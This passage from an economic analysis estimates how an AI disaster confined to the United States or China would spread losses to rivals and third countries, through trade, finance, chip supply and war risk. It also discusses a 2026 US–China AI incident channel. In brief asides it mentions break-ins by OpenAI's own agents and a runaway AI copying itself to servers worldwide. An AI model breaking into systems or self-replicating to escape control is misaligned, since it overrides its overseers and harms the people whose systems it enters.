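| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade, no sanctions or military response | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
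| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | World output 5% lower in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War involving the United States, Taiwan's chips lost, trade between the two sides cut, financial panic | World output about 10% lower in the first year, or $10 trillion |

Apollo estimates that a conflict set off by an AI system would cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and Bloomberg's estimate for a war is at the top of that range. None of these estimates includes nuclear weapons or assigns a monetary value to deaths.

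Bloomberg's estimates for individual countries show that a war would affect third countries very differently from an economic slump. China would lose 16.7 percent of its output, the United States 6.7 percent and Japan 13.5 percent. South Korea would lose 23.3 percent, a larger share than either of the powers fighting. It would lose Taiwanese chips, Chinese customers and safe shipping at the same time.

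Some of these losses would overlap with those of the disaster, so the two can't simply be added together. If American companies had already stopped buying chips, for example, losing the factories in Taiwan would cost them less.

### How small a risk of war would matter

The comparison that matters is between the economic harm another country suffers from a disaster and the additional risk of war. Let *E* be the country's economic loss, *C* its loss in a war, and *h* the increase in the probability of war that the disaster causes. The war risk is the larger harm, on average, if

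*h* × *C* > *E*, or *h* > *E* / *C*.

The table uses three losses from earlier sections. China and the third country each lose $60 billion in the hypothetical American disaster, and Federal Reserve economists estimate that the United States would lose $375 billion from a severe Chinese slump. The war losses come from Bloomberg, with South Korea's losses used for the third country. For a nuclear war, the table assumes that each country loses half its yearly output for ten years, which is a guess.

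| Country | Economic loss | *h* at which a conventional war matters as much | *h* at which a nuclear war matters as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, after an American disaster | $60 billion | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| United States, after a Chinese disaster | $375 billion | 19% | 0.25% |
| Third country with an income of $1 trillion | $60 billion | 26% | 1.2% |

The weaker the economic links, the more the risk of war matters relative to economic harm. If an American disaster would barely affect the Chinese economy, even a small rise in the risk of war would be enough to make war China's main concern. The third country would already suffer badly through the economic channels, so conventional war would have to become quite likely to matter as much there.

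Nobody can measure *h*, but a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a rough idea of the normal risk. The median nuclear expert put the chance of a nuclear conflict that kills more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5 percent, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates come to between 0.05 and 0.25 percent a year. If an AI disaster doubled this risk for one year, the increase would be roughly as large as the nuclear thresholds for China and the United States.

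This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The survey covered every nuclear power, including India and Pakistan, so the normal risk of a US–China nuclear war must be smaller than the survey's estimate. The assumed harm from nuclear war is so large that a tiny change in *h* decides the result, and the same method would make almost any remote danger look important. An AI disaster could also reduce the risk of nuclear war. That risk probably fell after the Soviet collapse, and a disaster might frighten two governments into cooperating.

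The false alarms, near-misses and crises described above all ended without a war between great powers, but there are too few of them to rule out a rise of one percentage point in the risk of such a war, let alone a few hundredths of a point.

### The AI incident channel of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to set up a channel meant to prevent mistakes that could turn an accident into a conflict. It grew out of Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May, the first of four expected in 2026. They agreed there to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

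On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks did not cover American restrictions on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to it in Washington. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House said would start by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

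Neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident or who would answer. The investor Stephen Wu asked AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would be at each end. Bessent and He, who prepared the agreement, are both economic officials. A message between finance ministries could arrive quickly but not reach the officers watching for missiles.

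Russia has mistaken a harmless event for a possible attack before. In January 1995, a scientific rocket launched off Norway looked to Russian radar operators like an American submarine missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. The Russians saw within minutes that the rocket was heading away from them.

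Governments can also talk in a crisis only if both are willing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, but China declined.

A definition of "incident" could borrow from the rules on nuclear accidents. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation, and governments then signed a convention on early notification. It requires them to report an accident if the radiation could cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The same rule for AI would leave out disasters that stay in one country, although these could still alarm a rival that saw power failures and troops on alert without knowing why. A definition based on "national security" would cover more, but it would let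 each government decide what to report, and each has reasons to hide an embarrassing accident.

Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, thinks a hotline might stop an incident like the one with the Chinese ship from growing into a war, but doubts it would help contain a runaway AI. If the AI had copied itself to servers around the world, a warning would let the other country protect its banks, but people might still not know how to stop the AI. This weakness matters less in a confined disaster, because the other country mainly needs to know that nobody is attacking it.

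In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would be used to warn of serious incidents, and that the wider talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the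 two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The new agreement goes further than one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The new one would also have done little to prevent the near-miss with the Chinese ship, because humans made every decision in that incident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments spell out which decisions must stay with people. He also said that concrete scenarios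 of how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking.

The US government may also not learn of an incident in time to report it. Companies run the most advanced systems, and the Trump administration has not announced any requirement that they report accidents. In November its AI task force was still discussing national reporting standards, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Until OpenAI noticed the break-ins by its own agents, no American official could have told Beijing that the break-ins were accidental.

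## Whether separating the American and Chinese economies limits the damage

If the United States and China cut their economic links before an AI disaster, less harm should spread from one to the other. They have been loosening those links since 2018, when President Trump put his first tariffs on Chinese goods. But much of their trade now runs through other countries, so the two economies are still connected, and each country is also giving up suppliers it might need after a disaster of its own.

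### How much the two countries still trade

American imports from China fell by more than 40% between 2018 and 2025. The table's 2025 trade values come from Opportimes' *Increase in the US trade deficit* (2026), and its 2026 figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026).

| Period | US goods imports from China | Share of all US goods imports | US goods exports to China |
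|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $539 billion | 21% | $120 billion |
| 2022 | $536 billion | 17% | $154 billion |
| 2025 | $308 billion | 9% | $106 billion |
| January to July 2026 | $165 billion | 8% | $68 billion |

American imports of Chinese goods seem to have stopped falling. After seasonal adjustment, they rose from $61 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $72 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese customs data show that, compared with a year earlier, shipments to the United States were 25 percent lower in October 2025 (The Independent, *China's exports fall 1.1% in October*, 2025) and 33 percent higher in October 2026 (BOL News, *China Trade Boom*, 2026).

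China counted about $420 billion of exports to the United States in 2025, over $100 billion more than the United States counted as imports from China. Tariffs give importers a reason to declare low values, so the American figures probably overstate how far the two economies have separated.

Investment has shrunk even more than trade. Chinese companies spent about $46 billion on American businesses in 2016 and about $5 billion in 2018, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, and they have invested little since. American companies own businesses in China worth around $120 billion, but that is only about 2 percent of their direct investment abroad. China also cut its holdings of US government bonds from nearly $1.2 trillion in 2018 to around $700 billion in 2025, though it may hold more through banks in other countries.

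### Trade by way of Vietnam and Mexico

*Global Supply Chains* (2023), by the economists Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor, found that China's share of American imports fell by about five percentage points between 2017 and 2022, while Vietnam's and Mexico's shares rose. Where China's share of a product fell by five points, the price of the Vietnamese version tended to rise by almost 10 percent and that of the Mexican version by about 3 percent. Over the same years, China traded more with Vietnam and Mexico and invested more there. Alfaro and Chor concluded that the United States probably still depended on China indirectly.

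In *Mapping the realignment of global value chains*, Qiu, Shin and Zhang (2023) of the Bank for International Settlements reached a similar conclusion from company records, comparing the customers and suppliers of more than 25,000 firms in December 2021 and June 2023. The chains from Chinese suppliers to American customers had become longer because companies from other countries, mainly in Asia, now stood between them. The network had not become denser, so firms had not gained a wider choice of suppliers.

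Routing Chinese goods through a third country doesn't reliably protect American buyers from a disaster in China. Suppose a Shenzhen factory that used to ship finished internet routers to Los Angeles now ships circuit boards to Vietnam, where another company assembles the routers. If an AI disaster closes the factory, American shops still run out of routers, but a few weeks later than they would have before. The assembler might absorb some of the loss. The damage from NotPetya faded after one step in the supply chain, but after the Tōhoku earthquake, sales fell at firms several steps away.

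American imports from Mexico, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand all reached records in July 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). Americans bought almost as much from Vietnam that month as from China. By September the American goods deficits with Mexico, Vietnam and Taiwan were each larger than the one with China (Cohen, *The U.S. trade deficit narrowed to $105.0 billion in September*).

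These figures mix rerouted Chinese goods with products that have little Chinese content. In the first seven months of 2026 the United States bought $139 billion of advanced technology products from Taiwan, up from $78 billion a year earlier, and $27 billion from China, down from $39 billion. Much of the Taiwanese increase is AI servers with chips made in Taiwan. Vietnam, by contrast, buys more from China than from any other country, about $140 billion in 2024. Trade statistics count an imported laptop as coming entirely from the country where it took its final form, so they don't measure how much of its value came from China.

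The same indirect trade exposes China to an American disaster. China exported $39.6 billion of chips in October 2026, more than twice the amount a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Many of China's chips go to factories elsewhere in Asia that make electronics for other markets. Dave Chia of Moody's Analytics says in Boston 25 News' *China's trade surplus surpasses $1 trillion for a 2nd straight year* (2026) that a correction in the AI boom "would hit China's exports hard". If the value of chip exports halved for a year, China would lose about $240 billion in sales, or 1.2 percent of its output before subtracting the cost of imported materials. That is more than twice the loss estimated earlier for a one-quarter fall in direct American purchases.

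### The truce, the tariffs and the chip rule

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the United States aimed to "de-risk, not to decouple", The Straits Times reported. De-risking usually means ending only the dependencies that would hurt in a crisis and keeping other trade.

A truce agreed in late 2025 limits the tariffs that the United States and China charge each other. It was due to end on 10 November 2026, but Trump and Xi extended it to 10 January 2027. They also want to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Neither side gave a starting date after their November summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

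On 25 November the Trump administration proposed a 20 percent tariff on most Chinese goods. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February, and Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) points out that the new rate for China would equal the old one. The proposed rate also stays within the truce's limit, but officials could raise it to 40 percent if China does not address their complaints about its excess factory capacity, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). Public hearings start on 25 January, about two weeks after the truce runs out.

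The proposal also targets indirect trade. Vietnam faces the highest rate, up to 35 percent, and American officials accuse it of encouraging other countries to route their goods through it, or of failing to stop them, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). If the tariff reduced that traffic, the United States would be less exposed to a Chinese disaster. But it would also buy less from the Vietnamese companies it would turn to if Chinese factories closed.

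On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule about computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese developers that could not buy the best American chips could still train their models on them in other countries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies in early 2025, according to an analyst in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

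Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of 2026. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work together, so a Chinese company can't stay under the limit by splitting its work among several sites. The rule also covers companies in other countries under American arms embargoes.

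Chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is. Officials will decide case by case, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule is not a ban.

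American policy had moved the other way in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell certain chips directly to China. For each type of chip, a seller could ship China up to half the number it sold for use in the United States.

The November rule could reduce one kind of spillover. Chinese developers who rent from American cloud companies would lose the service if an American disaster shut those companies down, and the rule gives these developers a reason to build at home. But a rented data centre in Malaysia would keep running after a disaster in China, as long as nobody there had to shut it down for safety. A Chinese company that had moved all its computing home would not have that backup.

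### Chips made in China

China could safely cut its links to American technology only if it could make its own replacements. In 2015 its government set a goal that by 2025 China would make 70 percent of the chips it uses. Outside estimates put the share at about a quarter in 2023. China imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024 and exported about $160 billion.

China is strongest in simple chips and is catching up in memory. Its best factories, owned by SMIC, can make processors for phones and AI systems, but they use older lithography machines that need more steps and produce more defective chips. The Dutch government bars ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced working chips.

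Chinese AI developers still seem to want American chips. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which American rules bar from China. This is one outsider's claim, and the companies have reason to hide such purchases. If he is right, China relies more on American chips for its most advanced models than its surge in chip exports suggests.

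If China became self-sufficient in advanced chips, it would lose less from an American disaster and could sell AI processors to America's former customers. Other countries would then have a second source of them. But China would depend more on its own factories, which a disaster at home could stop.

### Fewer links, fewer alternatives

A country that makes everything itself has no established foreign suppliers to turn to when its own factories fail. In 2022 American parents ran short of baby formula after the company Abbott closed a contaminated plant in Michigan. The United States made about 98 percent of its formula at home, because tariffs and labelling rules kept most foreign brands out. By early May more than 40 percent of formula products were out of stock, and the government relaxed the rules and flew in supplies from Europe.

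The formula from the German gas example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an input is worth 1.2 percent of national income and is very hard to replace, with an elasticity of 0.1, and an AI disaster destroys 40 percent of its production in the country where it happens.

| Where the country gets the input | Income lost after a disaster at home | Income lost after a disaster in the rival |
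|---|---|---|
| All from home | 8.3% | 0% |
| Half from each, and either version will do | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half from each, and every product needs both | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the middle case, a disaster in either country removes only a fifth of the country's supply, and a shortage of a fifth does far less than half as much damage as a shortage of two fifths. Relying on home production would be better only if a disaster in the rival country were about nine times as likely as one at home. In the last case, a disaster in either country can stop production, so self-reliance is slightly better if the two disasters are equally likely.

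Whether separation limits the damage depends on which links a government cuts. Reducing dependence on a rival makes sense for parts that only the rival makes, such as some rare-earth magnets, as long as somebody builds a second source. It makes less sense for things that both countries produce, such as ordinary chips or AI models for office work. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models, according to Singh. That would protect American firms from hidden faults in those models but would also remove a substitute if American services failed.

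*Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren, Lisicky and Tenreyro, 2020) supports the case for keeping trade links. Economists used to argue that trade makes a country's income less stable, because the country specialises in a few industries and suffers when one of them has a bad year. Caselli and colleagues pointed out that many shocks hit a whole country at once, and that an open economy can then buy more from abroad and sell to customers whose incomes have not fallen. They compared the two effects in a model of trade and found that trade had made income more stable in most of the countries they studied. An AI disaster that closed businesses across a country would be a country-wide shock.

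Their data end before the 2008 crisis, though, and describe ordinary ups and downs, not disasters. The protection comes from trading with many countries, so the United States could lose China as a partner and keep most of it, as long as its other partners did not themselves depend on China.

*Global supply chains in the pandemic* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2021) modelled the 2020 lockdowns in 64 countries. About a quarter of the average loss of output came through foreign suppliers and customers. Yet when each country made its own inputs in the model, the average country did no better, because its own workers were locked down too. Foreign supply helped most when a country's lockdown was stricter than those abroad, and the country of origin would be in that position after a confined disaster.

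In the earlier formula for the loss abroad, separation reduces *p*, the fraction that reaches other countries, but it can increase *S*, the loss in the country of origin, because that country recovers more slowly without foreign help. These effects partly cancel out, but the rival would probably still lose less in total, while the country of origin would be worse off.

### The yearly cost of separation

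Separation costs money every year, whether or not a disaster happens. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), an IMF paper by Aiyar, Chen and colleagues, reviewed models of a world economy split into blocs. The long-run loss from trade barriers alone ranged from 0.2 percent of world output, if the split is mild and countries adapt easily, to almost 7 percent, if it is severe and they don't. At today's prices, that is about $230 billion to $8 trillion a year. If blocs also stopped sharing technology, some countries could lose 8 to 12 percent of their output.

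Separation can be thought of as insurance against a Chinese slump. Suppose it cost the United States 0.2 percent of its output, or $60 billion a year, and prevented the entire $375 billion loss that Federal Reserve economists would expect from a severe slump. Separation would pay off only if such slumps came more often than about once every six years. If each loss lasted three years instead of one, once every 19 years would be enough. If separation cost 1 percent of output, slumps with one-year losses would have to come almost every year.

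This calculation leaves out the other benefits of separation, above all protection against deliberate pressure, such as China's mineral controls. Governments that separate for that reason also gain the protection against accidents. But the calculation favors separation by assuming that cutting trade would prevent the entire loss.

### What separation would leave in place

Cutting trade would not stop a market panic. In the Federal Reserve economists' second model, panic accounted for about two thirds of the American loss from a severe Chinese slump. If Americans traded less with China and knew less about it, an accident there might frighten them less, or China's silence afterward might frighten them more.

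The two economies would also still share suppliers and customers. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix each make roughly 40 percent of one of their main types of memory chip in Chinese factories. If those factories closed, American server makers would pay more for memory even if they had never bought anything from a Chinese company. South Korea would also have less to spend on American and Chinese goods. To remove this exposure, the United States would have to persuade its allies to separate from China too, and the IMF's higher estimates are for a world split in that way.

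Separation could make war more likely. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. It found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, because they would lose that trade in a war, and more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world, because they could do without any single partner. The United States and China now trade less with each other than in 2018 and more with everyone else, and the study linked both kinds of change to a higher risk of war.

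Most of the conflicts in that study were small and did not involve two nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons probably restrain such countries more than lost sales do. Dependence can also cause disputes, as China's mineral controls have shown. But the argument is especially strong for Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies need chips from TSMC, a war that wrecked its factories would hurt China badly. The closer China comes to making its own chips, the less it would lose by attacking during an American disaster.

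## Who would lose how much: two worked cases

A disaster confined to the United States or China could harm every country, but very unequally. The country of origin would lose the most. Its rival would lose a small share of its income, while some smaller countries would lose a much larger share. On this view, Angell was right that trade and credit carry losses abroad, and Jackson was right that a runner-up can still come out ahead.

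The main reason to expect this is that very large economies buy mostly from themselves. Statistics on trade in value added count the income each country earns from a product, wherever it was finished, so Chinese parts in a router assembled in Vietnam count toward China's total. According to *The United States remains China's top final export destination* (2025), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, 88 percent of the value added that people in China consumed in 2022 came from China, and the United States supplied the same share of its own. Few small economies supply nearly as much of what they consume.

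The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 shows how unequal losses can be. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports an IMF estimate that the closure would have reduced world growth that year by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adjusted. New shipping routes, extra production elsewhere, stockpiles and the world economy's lower use of oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. But the IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10 percent. Some of that loss is direct war damage, such as at Qatar's Ras Laffan plant, and doesn't count as spillover.

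### A cyberattack priced country by country

Few published estimates divide the cost of a single shock between countries. The insurance market Lloyd's (2023) produced one with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They imagined a cyberattack on a major payment system that disrupts business around the world, and compared world output over five years with a forecast without the attack. The mildest version, with a 3.3 percent chance of happening within five years, would cost $2.2 trillion, and the worst, with a 0.12 percent chance, would cost $16 trillion. The probability-weighted average is $3.5 trillion.

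The table compares the three largest national losses with the size of each economy in 2023.

| Country | Loss over five years | Share of the world's loss | Share of world output | Loss as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.1 trillion | 31% | 26% | 4.0% |
| China | $470 billion | 13% | 17% | 2.6% |
| Japan | $200 billion | 6% | 4% | 4.8% |

Japan loses a larger share of its income than either great power. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* rates each country's vulnerability by its e-commerce and its financial sector, and projects a full recovery by the third year.

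These figures measure countries' exposure to an attack that affects all of them, not spillover. Lloyd's *Research methodology* describes two kinds of model. One treats the event as a single worldwide shock and adds up the national losses. The other estimates what an event such as a volcanic eruption would cost each region if it happened there. The payments scenario uses the worldwide model, so we can't tell how much of China's $470 billion loss comes from failed payments in China and how much from lost sales to Americans.

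Lloyd's (2024) later published a scenario that looks more like an AI disaster, because it begins with the sudden collapse of a key industry and spreads to connected sectors and countries. The world loses $5.2 trillion over five years. In the version of *Counting the economic cost* for this scenario, North America loses $1.6 trillion, or 1.2 percent of its output, and Greater China loses $972 billion, or about 1 percent. The gap between them is much smaller than in the payments scenario. The modellers assumed that centrally planned economies are less connected to world finance, but it is unclear how far they applied this to China. They also did not name the country where the collapse begins.

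### If the disaster is American

The two cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. In the first, an AI disaster costs the United States 5 percent of a year's output, or $1.6 trillion, about twice the percentage fall in output in 2009. A more extreme version costs 20 percent, or $6.5 trillion, a larger percentage fall than in any single year of the Great Depression.

China's net loss is the sum of its losses through each channel, minus its gains:

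*l* = *e*₁ × *p*₁ + *e*₂ × *p*₂ + … − *b*.

Here *e* is the part of China's output that depends on a channel, *p* is the fraction of that part that disappears, and *b* is what China gains. The assumptions are:

- **Demand.** In 2022 almost 15 percent of the value added produced in China went to customers abroad, and Americans consumed 19 percent of that, according to BOFIT. American customers therefore account for about 2.8 percent of Chinese output. Imports usually fall faster than income in a slump, so Americans cut these purchases by 10 percent in the smaller disaster and 40 percent in the larger one.
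- **AI hardware.** At October's rate, China exports about $475 billion of chips a year. Half of their value is Chinese, and a quarter of the orders disappear, or half of them in the larger disaster. Some of these chips end up in American products, so this overlaps with the first channel.
- **Finance.** Higher interest margins cost China a quarter of the 1.1 percent of output that the Bank of England estimated for Britain, because China controls the movement of money across its borders. Chinese owners of American shares also spend slightly less. In the larger disaster the loss is four times as large.
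- **Supply.** American value added makes up about 1.3 percent of what China consumes. It shrinks by the same percentage as American output, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, one of the estimates from the Tōhoku earthquake.
- **Gains.** American companies export about $3.4 trillion of goods and services a year. They lose a tenth of those sales, or 40 percent in the larger disaster. Chinese companies take over a fifth of the lost sales, and 80 percent of that revenue is Chinese income.

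| Effect on China | United States loses 5% | United States loses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | $60 billion | $240 billion |
| AI hardware | $60 billion | $120 billion |
| Finance | $65 billion | $260 billion |
| Supply | $15 billion | $100 billion |
| Gains | −$55 billion | −$220 billion |
| **Net loss** | **$145 billion** | **$500 billion** |
| Share of Chinese output | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Share of the American loss | 9% | 8% |

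China loses something, so it meets the weakest test of a shared loss. It fails the second test because its loss, as a share of income, is about a seventh of the American loss in the smaller disaster and about a ninth in the larger.

The third test depends on *w*, the value that China's government puts on gaining on the United States. In the smaller disaster, China loses 0.7 points and the United States loses 4.3 points more than China does. China's government would regard this as a loss only if *w* is below 0.16. For the larger disaster, *w* would have to be below 0.13. The larger disaster hurts China more, but on these assumptions its government is also slightly more likely to see the outcome as a gain.

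Both earlier IMF estimates suggest these figures are too low. For a 5 percent fall in American output, Abdel-Latif and Popescu's results imply an average loss of about 1.6 percent in emerging economies, and the AI slump scenario in *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* implies nearly 3 percent outside the United States. China is larger and financially more closed than most countries, so it should lose less than these averages. If it lost as much as the average emerging economy, the limit on *w* would rise to about 0.47.

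### If the disaster is Chinese

In the second case, China loses 5 percent of its output, or $1.1 trillion, or in the more extreme version 20 percent, or $4.3 trillion. The method is the same, with these assumptions:

- **Demand.** Foreigners produced 12 percent of the value added that China consumed in 2022, and the American share of that was 11 percent, according to BOFIT. This is worth about 0.9 percent of American output. It is probably less today, because American goods exports to China have fallen since 2022. China cuts these purchases by 10 or 40 percent.
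- **Supply.** Chinese value added makes up about 1.9 percent of what Americans consume, and the elasticity is again 0.2.
- **Finance.** The calculation includes half of the panic effect in the Federal Reserve economists' second model, because investors abroad have not reacted to every Chinese sell-off. This comes to about 0.11 percent of American output for each percent that China loses.
- **Gains.** China exports about $3.8 trillion of goods a year and loses a tenth of those sales, or 40 percent. American companies take over only a tenth of the lost sales, because countries such as Vietnam and India are better placed to replace Chinese factories.

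| Effect on the United States | China loses 5% | China loses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | $30 billion | $120 billion |
| Supply | $35 billion | $220 billion |
| Finance | $180 billion | $720 billion |
| Gains | −$30 billion | −$120 billion |
| **Net loss** | **$215 billion** | **$940 billion** |
| Share of American output | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of the Chinese loss | 20% | 22% |

China and the United States lose the same share of income from a 5 percent disaster in the other country. China's loss is spread fairly evenly between demand, AI hardware and finance. About three quarters of the American loss, before subtracting gains, comes from finance, so it depends heavily on whether investors panic. The limits on *w* are similar, at 0.16 for the smaller disaster and 0.17 for the larger.

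The result agrees with the Federal Reserve economists' first method, which implies an American loss of about 0.7 percent, but this is weak confirmation because the finance figure comes from the same group. Abdel-Latif and Popescu's broadest estimate would put the American loss at more than 3 percent, though that may be too high.

### The third countries

For third countries, the table scales up results from the two earlier spillover studies, using Abdel-Latif and Popescu's for an American disaster and the Federal Reserve economists' for a Chinese one. Taiwan needs a separate estimate because it sells so much AI hardware. At the early 2026 rate, the United States buys about $240 billion of advanced technology products from Taiwan a year. Perhaps a third of that is Taiwanese income, since the price of an AI server also includes Nvidia's profit and South Korean memory. As in the Chinese case,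 a quarter of the orders disappear in the smaller disaster and half in the larger.

| Disaster | Who loses | Loss if the country of origin loses 5% | Loss if it loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | China | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| American | Other advanced economies, on average | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| American | Emerging economies, on average | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| American | Taiwan | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Chinese | United States | 0.7% | 2.9% |
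| Chinese | Other rich countries | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Chinese | Emerging economies that export commodities | 3.8% | 15% |

If a loss counts as comparable when it is at least half the origin country's loss as a share of income, commodity exporters pass the second test after a Chinese disaster of either size. Taiwan passes after the smaller American disaster and narrowly fails after the larger one. The average advanced economy fails in every case, though it still loses a larger share of its income than the rival does.

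That ranking is more certain for Taiwan and the commodity exporters than for the others. The figures for third countries do not subtract gains in the same way as those for the rival, and the difference between China's 0.7 percent and other advanced economies' 1.0 percent is well within the margin of error. Using Abdel-Latif and Popescu's separate estimates for Chinese demand and supply would cut the estimated loss of other rich countries after a Chinese disaster to about 1 percent.

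Some of the countries with the most to lose have also gained the most from the AI boom. Taiwan and South Korea account for 62 percent of the world's net trade in AI computing hardware, according to NOWnews' *全球經濟靠「AI一條腿」！IMF警告崩盤恐重創股市* (2026). The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, more than twice its April forecast, and by 4.3 percent in 2027. A 3 percent loss in 2027 would therefore leave Taiwan growing slowly, while an 8 percent loss would cause a deep recession. A copper or oil exporter that had gained nothing from AI would not have this growth to offset its losses.

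### Adding the risk of war

The figures so far exclude war. The table shows *h*, the break-even increase in the probability of war, for each country in the worked cases. As before, *h* is the country's economic loss divided by its loss in a war, so at that increase the added expected loss from war equals the economic loss. The war losses are again Bloomberg's estimates for the first year of a war over Taiwan.

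| Country | Loss in a war | *h* at which war matters more, 5% disaster | *h* at which war matters more, 20% disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, after an American disaster | 16.7% | 4% | 14% |
| United States, after a Chinese disaster | 6.7% | 10% | 43% |
| Japan, after an American disaster | 13.5% | 8% | 30% |

The American threshold is highest because Bloomberg expects the United States to lose much less than China or Japan in such a war. After a 20 percent disaster in China, the chance of war would have to rise to almost 50 percent before war mattered more to the United States than the lost trade and the panic.

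A small increase in the probability of nuclear war could add as much expected loss as all the economic channels combined. If such a war cost each great power half its output for ten years, the same guess as before, the increase would need to be about 0.13 percentage points in the smaller disaster and about half a point in the larger one.

War risk also affects the third test. If an American disaster raised the probability of a conventional war by 4 percentage points, China's expected loss would double to 1.3 percent of output. The limit on *w* would rise from 0.16 to 0.34, even after counting the expected American loss from the war. A Chinese government could then care a good deal about its rank and still regard the disaster as a loss.

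### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the smaller American disaster, where China's net loss was 0.7 percent of output.

| Assumption | Range | China's net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in American purchases from China | 5% to 20% | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Fall in orders for AI hardware | None to half | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| Financial effects | None to as strong as in Britain | 0.4% to 1.5% |
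| Elasticity of substitution for American supplies | 1 to 0.03 | 0.7% to 0.8% |
| Gains from lost American exports | Twice as large to none | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Increase in the probability of a conventional war | 0 to 1 point | 0.7% to 0.8% |

Finance matters most in the smaller disaster, but none of these changes alone turns China's loss into a gain or brings it near half the American loss. Several together could produce a net gain. If the financial effects and the fall in hardware orders were zero, American purchases fell by only 5 percent and the gains doubled, China would come out about $65 billion ahead. That is the best outcome for China within these ranges, and it would require investors to treat the disaster as a purely American problem.

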